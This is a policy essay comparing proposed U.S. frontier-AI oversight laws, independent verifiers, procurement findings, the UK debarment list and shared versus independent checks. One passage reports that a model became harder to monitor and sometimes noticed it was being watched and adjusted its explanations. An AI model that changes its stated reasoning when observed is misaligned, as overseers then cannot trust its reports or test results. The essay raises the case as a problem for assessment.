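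As Hashim observed, the draft reads like the work of a company that the executive branch has already punished once. After the events of 2026, wanting an independent judge is understandable, but going to court takes time. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, it waited 17 days for a provisional ruling. Judges can act faster in an emergency, but Commerce would need to have its technical case ready, and a model that had escaped its developer's control could do a lot of damage in a few days.

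Anthropic told its critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later went further. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would provide for independent testing, let the government block unsafe models, and give evaluators inside companies "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His proposal is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the leaked draft.

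### The four proposals compared

The FRONTIER row is based on the July text. The other rows are based on accounts by Hashim and colleagues, by Hashim alone, and by Baker Botts. "Not described" means that those accounts leave the point out.

| Proposal | Who is judged | By whom | On what standard | Appeal | Effect on contracts, grants or agency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The assessor, then the developer; a model only in an emergency | Commerce licenses IVOs, which assess developers; the Secretary issues emergency orders | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for an order, imminent catastrophic risk | No formal appeal from an assessment; a hearing and then a court for an order | None |
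| MONITOR Act | The model, before release | A Commerce regulator, relying on IVOs | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| SAFE AI Act | The model, before release or internal use | Government evaluators inside the company; the Secretary can block release | Safety standards set by the government | Not described, though the sponsors promise due process | Not described |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer and its models | Self-certified evaluators; a judge decides whether to block | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A judge decides from the start | Not described |

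### No clause on federal contracts or grants

The July text of FRONTIER does not connect an assessment or an emergency order to federal contracts, grants or agencies' own use of a model. Its only provision on government purchasing preserves the states' power to set rules for the AI they buy and use. Published accounts of the other three proposals mention no such link either, but this is weaker evidence because a summary can easily omit a procurement clause.

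A contracting officer could still consider a FRONTIER assessment along with other evidence. The officer would usually see only the public version, because the bill gives only Commerce and the Attorney General access to the full report. A heavily redacted assessment might be as unhelpful as the short summaries in the FDA's precertification pilot.

An agency could also write its solicitation to require a favourable assessment. That would shut out every developer below the top tier, since smaller companies would have no reason to hire an IVO. A small company with an excellent model for reading X-rays would lose the contract because it lacked an assessment that Congress had decided it did not need.

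An emergency order would be an official finding about the danger a model poses. It would be poor grounds for debarring a developer that had reported the danger promptly and honestly. A court ruling that a developer had knowingly published a false safety report, which FRONTIER forbids, would be much more useful to other agencies.

The clause that makes the emergency procedure exclusive could restrict other agencies. An agency could probably still decline to buy a model, because it would be limiting only its own use. But if officials told all federal contractors to stop using the model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could argue that the officials had restricted the model's release without following the emergency procedure.

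### Whether assessors can measure safety practice

All four proposals assume that an outsider can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. A company's own documents are the easiest thing to examine. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

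The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or named a capability level at which they would pause development.

The study shows that assessors can compare frameworks in detail and find specific gaps. But it scored documents, so a company that wrote an excellent plan and ignored it would score higher than a careful company that published little. The weights also reflect the researchers' judgment of what matters, and the scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding.

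An IVO would be better placed, because FRONTIER entitles it to access a developer's records, staff and systems. It could check whether the company ran a promised test before a launch, or whether a manager overruled the safety team. Evaluators who worked inside the company every day, as under the SAFE AI Act, would probably learn more. Accounting and nuclear safety already use this kind of checking, and there is no obvious reason it would fail for AI.

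FRONTIER's standard is harder to apply because, to decide whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, an IVO needs some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and a view on how much risk is tolerable. If developers have mostly not set numerical limits, each IVO will have to choose its own. Two competent IVOs could then examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions because one accepted more risk.

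Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. OpenAI, for example, found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, and the model sometimes recognized that it was being watched and adjusted its explanations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Yet in one internal safety test, Astra's share of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for an earlier model. An assessor who saw only the test result would think better of the model than one who also knew about the monitoring problems.

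For now, assessors can probably establish whether a developer keeps its promises and reports honestly, but they are much less able to certify that its risks are acceptable. A law that required a finding on promises and honest reporting, and attached firm consequences to it, would be sounder than one that relied on a finding of acceptable risk.

### Shortage, capture and barriers to new firms

Few people can do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discussed a different blueprint that also relied on private assessors. It pointed out that there were only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might assess them faster and more independently itself. It added that requiring CAISI to clear models would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with releases. The SAFE AI Act would face the same difficulty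 as soon as it took effect.

The FRONTIER Act includes provisions for a shortage of IVOs. IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs. Developers would not need an assessment until a year after Commerce had licensed the first IVO with room for a client. This delay would avoid punishing developers for a shortage they did not cause, but if no IVO ever qualified, the assessment requirement would never take effect.

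Because the developer chooses its own IVO, there is a risk of capture. An IVO has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so losing one could take away a large part of its income. Under FRONTIER, an IVO must be independent to hold a licence, and Commerce must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified prove unsafe for reasons it missed. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praised the idea of competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

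The bill limits IVOs' accountability by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organizations would take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But under this protection a negligent IVO mainly risks losing its licence, and Commerce would be reluctant to revoke the licence if no other IVO could take over. The July text also sets no limit on how long an IVO may serve the same developer. Government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, though they too may come to see things a company's way, or hope for a job there, after spending years inside it.

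The third objection is that safety rules protect the leading companies from competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's safety concerns were genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Those rivals include Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

FRONTIER's tiers limit the burden on new companies fairly well. A new company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development needs no framework, auditor or IVO, even if its model passes the computing threshold. By the time it has spent $10 billion, the cost of an assessment will be small compared with its other expenses. Requiring approval before release could be much harder on a newcomer, because it may run out of money while it waits, whereas an established developer can rely on revenue from its existing models.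 A licensing law could reduce this harm by setting a deadline for each decision, but the agency would then need enough skilled evaluators to meet it.

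## What the cases share, and where a single licensing finding would fail

Officials have tried many ways to make one finding count in several decisions. The table compares nine American examples with the United Kingdom's debarment list, a central register of suppliers that public bodies must or may exclude.

| Finding | Subject judged | Strength of effect | Reach | Expiry | Exceptions | Hearing |
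|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility determination | A company's fitness for one contract | Automatic for that contract; an adverse finding is evidence elsewhere | One award | Applies once | Certificate of competency for small companies | Notice and an informal reply if officials doubt its integrity |
| Suspension or debarment (BP) | A company's present responsibility | Automatic | New contracts and grants across the executive branch | Usually within three years | A written compelling reason | A reply, with witnesses if important facts are in dispute |
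| Section 1260H listing (Hesai) | A company's links to China's military | Automatic | Three departments | Reviewed at least yearly | Indirect Pentagon purchases until June 2027 | A written reply before listing |
| Section 4713 designation (Anthropic) | A supplier's risk to Pentagon systems | Automatic | Pentagon contracts and their subcontracts | Still in force in mid-November 2026 | Work outside those contracts | After the designation |
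| FedRAMP certification | A cloud service's security | Presumptive | Federal agencies | Depends on continuing security reports | A demonstrable need for more | None, but an agency must record why it finds a package deficient |
| FDA precertification (pilot) | A software company's methods | Would have replaced some or all product review | One regulator | A merger or repeated failures could trigger a new appraisal | Riskier new products still needed review | Companies volunteered |
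| RKO's disqualification | A broadcaster's candour | Automatic on the facts, open on the consequence | RKO's other licences | No fixed date | Good programming could count in its favour | Required before the FCC decided the other licences |
| Executive Order 14409 designation | A model's cyber capabilities | None on contracts or release | Early access for officials and partners | Not published | Not published | None |
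| FRONTIER Act assessment (bill) | A developer's control of catastrophic risk | Evidentiary | Any agency that chooses to consider it | A new report at least every six months | Smaller developers | A reply to the assessor |
| UK debarment listing | A supplier's misconduct and the chance of a repeat | Automatic or discretionary, depending on the ground | Public contracts in most of the UK | Usually up to five years | Private utilities and some direct awards | A reply during the investigation; appeal on the law only |

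Nearly all the findings with automatic effect are adverse. The exception is the small-business certificate of competency, which covers one company and one contract. FedRAMP's favourable finding applies more widely, but it creates only a presumption, and only about a security assessment. Agencies accept each other's facility clearances fairly freely, but these are also limited to a single question.

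A finding with wider reach doesn't reliably come with a fuller hearing. Debarment can involve witnesses, whereas Hesai was entitled only to a written exchange. Findings that reach many agencies do tend to have exceptions, mostly because some agency turns out to need the excluded supplier.

### The United Kingdom's debarment list

The *Procurement Act 2023* lets a British minister put a supplier on a single published list that public bodies across most of the country must check. The power took effect on 24 February 2025. The Debarment Review Service, a government office, investigates suppliers and makes recommendations, and a Cabinet Office minister decides. A separate Cabinet Office unit handles national security cases.

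Each ground for listing is either mandatory or discretionary. A contracting authority (a public body that buys under the Act) must exclude a supplier listed on a mandatory ground. It may keep one listed on a discretionary ground, but the Debarment Review Service tells it to do so only for good reasons, such as a shortage of other suppliers or a contract critical to its operations. In practice, a discretionary listing is therefore close to a presumption of exclusion.

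The rules cover local councils, the health service and universities as well as government departments, so they reach further than an American debarment, which does not bind states or cities. They apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in Scotland, according to the competition regulator, the CMA (2025). Private utilities can choose whether to exclude a supplier even when the ground for exclusion is mandatory. An authority may also award a contract directly to a listed supplier if an overriding public interest justifies it, for example in some defence cases or extreme emergencies.

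The Act covers public contracts but not research grants, and some large AI purchases may also fall outside it. Osborne Clarke's *Regulated procurement* (2026) describes a new policy under which departments decide case by case whether to exempt certain contracts from procurement law on national security grounds. The policy covers AI contracts worth £5 million or more that mainly concern AI hardware, AI built into critical infrastructure, or tools that process sensitive personal data. According to the Welsh Government, authorities may consider the list when they award exempted contracts but need not follow it. The list could therefore be weakest for the AI purchases where an untrustworthy supplier would do the most harm.

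A supplier can avoid listing by showing that it has reformed, which British officials call "self-cleaning". To list a supplier, the minister must be satisfied that a ground for exclusion applies and that the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to recur. The supplier can point to compensation it has paid, managers it has replaced, new training, or an offer to let officials monitor its progress. The minister also considers how long ago the misconduct occurred. American debarring officials weigh very similar factors.

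Before listing a supplier, the minister must give it notice of the investigation and a chance to respond. The supplier then has eight working days after the decision to ask a court to suspend the listing. A full appeal must show that the minister made a material mistake of law, which is a narrow ground for a company that mainly disputes the facts.

The list has hardly been a test of this, because it was still empty on 3 August 2026, according to a freedom of information reply from the Ministry of Defence (2026). Fitzgerald, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *Procurement Pulse UK*, reported at the end of November that the Debarment Review Service had revised its procedures. They did not mention a first listing, though that doesn't prove there had been none. A new central office can act faster. Canada's office suspended 10 suppliers, six provisionally, and declared another 13 ineligible in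 its first two years, according to Western Standard's *Federal supplier watchdog blacklists 23 contractors in two years*.

The British government's best-known attempt to use the list has stalled. In February 2025 ministers announced investigations of seven organizations that a public inquiry had criticized over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats. The government paused the investigations that July, after police and prosecutors asked it to consider waiting until any criminal proceedings were over (BBC, *Investigation into bans for Grenfell firms paused*). A minister said police and prosecutors feared the investigations could prejudice those proceedings (Parallel Parliament, *Grenfell Tower*, 2025). Police have since asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 companies (Scottish Construction Now, *Police submit Grenfell investigation file to Crown Prosecution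 Service*), so the pause could last for years.

Meanwhile, each council or hospital can exclude a supplier on its own assessment, but it may not treat the investigation as proof of anything. If the central list were the only way to exclude a supplier, a delay in one office would leave every authority unprotected.

### One licence for every decision

Suppose Congress set up a licensing board for frontier AI and declared a developer trustworthy for all federal purposes if and only if it held a licence. In January the board checks a developer's incident reports against internal records, interviews managers and tests how well the company protects its model's weights. It then grants the company a three-year licence.

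The developer wants to release its model publicly, sell a version to a benefits agency, win a research grant and have the agency run the model on its own systems. Public release is the easiest of these to regulate, because Congress would need only one clause forbidding release without a licence and another setting a penalty.

The contract is harder, because the contracting officer must affirmatively find the developer responsible. Congress would have to require the officer to accept the licence as conclusive proof of responsibility, much as officers must accept a certificate of competency. The licence would then have to replace all seven standards in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, including those on financial resources and delivery dates, which the board never examined. Even then, a responsible developer could lose to a better or cheaper bid. If the licence decided the award, every licensed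 developer would have the same claim to the same contract.

A refusal of a license would be simpler to carry over to procurement. One of the seven standards is eligibility under other laws, so a clause making unlicensed developers ineligible for contracts would bind contracting officers through the existing rules.

Grants would need their own clause telling officials to treat the licence as conclusive in the risk review. Congress would also have to name the Pentagon's prototype agreements, because they fall outside the ordinary contracting rules. A recent law on biotechnology shows that one statute can cover both contracts and grants. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, once the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists a biotechnology company of concern, agencies may not buy its biotechnology equipment or services. They also may not give contracts, grants or loans to others who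 use that equipment or those services in federally funded work.

But that law only sets out whom agencies must avoid. A clause that made the grant depend only on the developer's licence would have to override the agency's judgment about whether the research was worth funding.

To make the licence binding on agency use, Congress would have to amend title 44 of the U.S. Code, which leaves each agency responsible for the security of its own systems. The amendment would treat the licence as an authorization to run the model on any federal system, for any task. Congress would also need to decide who is responsible for a breach, because the head of the agency could no longer refuse to authorize the model.

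### Where the licence would fail

A single licensing finding could fail first at the research grant. The board found that the developer reported incidents honestly and guarded its weights well, but grant officials need to know whether it can account for public money. Its bookkeeping is poor, and if the licence were conclusive, they could not attach conditions to the award.

An adverse finding can have just as little to do with what the next official must decide. In early 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended more than 1,000 companies from one contracting programme because they missed a deadline for financial documents, according to Holland & Knight's *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension And Debarment In Federal Contracting*. The agency acted under that programme's own rules. If any such suspension were treated as proof that a company is generally untrustworthy, a company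 could lose its research grants over a late filing.

By June the developer has released a much more capable model, a new investor has taken control, and the head of security has left. The licence still has two and a half years to run. The board may have been right in January, but agencies would be relying on its judgment of people who no longer run the company and a model the company no longer sells.

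The benefits agency first uses the model to summarize published rules for its staff, then wants it to pick out claimants whom investigators should check for fraud. The board has examined neither use. A bad summary wastes an employee's time, but a false suspicion could delay someone's rent money.

If the fraud tool exposed claimants' records and Congress had left the agency's duties in place, the agency's head would be answerable for a system that the licensing law had not allowed the agency to refuse. Congress could transfer responsibility to the board, but the board would have decided knowing very little about the agency's data or how its staff use the tool.

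In the second year the board learns that the developer concealed the theft of its model's weights, and it wants to revoke the licence, but several agencies now depend on the model. Buyers can misjudge how easily they could switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Hegseth told Anthropic at their February 2026 meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Yet three days later the President's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's technology.

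Fujitsu is an older example of the same dependence. Failures linked to its Horizon software contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of British sub-postmasters. According to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*, the company said it had voluntarily paused bids for new government contracts, but it still sought extensions and new contracts from existing customers, including a £61 million contract for a system that processes tax returns. A board that expected this kind of dependence might hesitate to revoke a licence, as the EPA hesitated over BP.

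The president could also use the board to punish a developer for criticism. If the developer had concealed nothing but its chief executive criticized the administration, board members who feared dismissal could announce that they no longer trusted the company. That single decision would end its public releases, contracts and grants. Narrower measures let a company keep more of its business. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that the section 3252 designation would not stop Pentagon contractors from using Claude on other work. They said it would not even stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a Pentagon system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

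Separate decisions protect imperfectly against this. Many agencies dropped Anthropic as soon as the President told them to, but because the agencies decided separately, the California court could examine each agency's action.

Finally, the licence would be binding only within the limits of federal power. California could require its own assessment unless Congress overrode state law. Congress cannot override British law, so a British contracting authority could treat an American licence as evidence at most. Several authorities would still assess the developer's trustworthiness, and they could reach different conclusions.

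### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Even when ten agencies need to answer the same question, they may do better to answer it separately. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a company is unfit, and all ten agencies follow one expert board that would wrongly clear it 10% of the time. If the agencies instead checked the company themselves, with less expertise, each would wrongly clear it 20% of the time, independently of the others.

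| | One shared finding | Ten independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies misled | 10 × 10% = 1 | 10 × 20% = 2 |
| Chance that at least one is misled | 10% | About 89% |
| Chance that all ten are misled | 10% | About 1 in 10 million |

The shared finding halves the average number of mistakes, so it is better when each mistake does its own limited damage. For example, a poor chatbot annoys staff at one agency about as much whether or not nine other agencies have the same problem. The shared finding is also better when a single mistake can harm everyone. If a dishonest supplier could use one agency's network to reach the rest, ten separate checks would give it ten chances to get in.

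Separate checks are better when agencies failing together is much worse than their failing one at a time. If all ten agencies have to switch off the same model on the same day, none can lend another a working system, and claimants, patients and taxpayers all wait at once. Suppose each misled agency suffers one unit of damage, and a failure at all ten adds some extra damage. The shared finding is worse if the extra damage exceeds ten units, making the joint failure more than twice as damaging as ten isolated ones.

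Real checks are rarely independent. Ten agencies that rely on the same falsified test report from the developer may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, either all ten are misled or none is, and the chance that all are misled is 20%, twice the board's 10%. Separate reviews are therefore worth paying for only if the reviewers gather some evidence of their own.

The same reasoning applies to wrongly rejecting a sound company. If the board makes that mistake, the company loses all its customers instead of the one it would lose through a single agency's mistake. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies already creates this kind of risk, because being on it is also a ground for being put on OMB's biotechnology list. A judge provisionally blocked the Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec over factual errors. Without that ruling, the errors could have led to a second set of bans.

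Greenberg Traurig noted that OMB could still list WuXi AppTec on separate grounds by the statutory deadline of 18 December 2026. That route includes a notice-and-review process, so OMB would at least have to consider the company for itself.

### Remedies compared

Publishing a separate finding on each question would fix more of these failures than any other single remedy. The board could publish one finding on honest reporting and another on the security of the weights, each with its evidence and limits. The grant officials could use the finding on honesty and examine the accounts themselves. British law already takes a similar approach to national security. A listing on the mandatory ground has to describe the contracts it covers, and the supplier may still compete for others. A specific finding is also harder to use as punishment, because officials have to state a charge that the company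 can answer and a court can test. The board would have more work, however, and busy buyers might still treat several good findings as general approval of the company.

A rebuttable presumption would then save agencies from repeating the board's work. The contracting officer would accept the board's finding on whether the developer reports honestly, but could still reject it for a recorded reason, such as an engineer's complaint about altered test results. This would work less well if officials lacked the time or knowledge to disagree. GAO found patchy monitoring of cloud services, which suggests that many officials would accept findings without checking them. The presumption also would not cover the model's accuracy on benefits claims if the board had not tested it.

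Expiry and reopening deal with changes in the model or the company. Britain's usual limit of up to five years is far too long for a favourable finding about a frontier developer, though it may suit a construction company. A one-year limit would be more sensible, with an earlier review after a major new model, a change of control or a serious security incident. The company also needs a way to reopen an adverse finding. The biotechnology law requires OMB to answer a petition for removal within 90 days.

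A right to reopen a finding is worth little if the developer doesn't promptly receive the reasons for it. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it didn't receive one of the Pentagon's determinations, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

If findings expire quickly, a busy board could let a sound developer's finding lapse. Congress would need to provide for automatic extensions when the board caused the delay, and for a fallback if the board stopped working. The Pentagon had to improvise a fallback in July 2026, when it suspended the part of its cybersecurity scheme that requires outside assessors. Mondaq's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* reported that the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove those requirements from open solicitations, while contractors continued to assess themselves.

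When nobody can replace a supplier, the main remedy is a written exception. The benefits agency could keep using the model after the board's adverse finding, but the agency's head would have to state why, which tasks could continue, what extra safeguards applied and when the exception would end. The agency would also need a plan to move to another model, because otherwise it could renew the exception indefinitely.

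Replacing a supplier can be slow even with a plan. The Post Office has hired two companies to eventually take over running its branch systems from Fujitsu, but it has also extended Fujitsu's Horizon contract to the end of March 2027.
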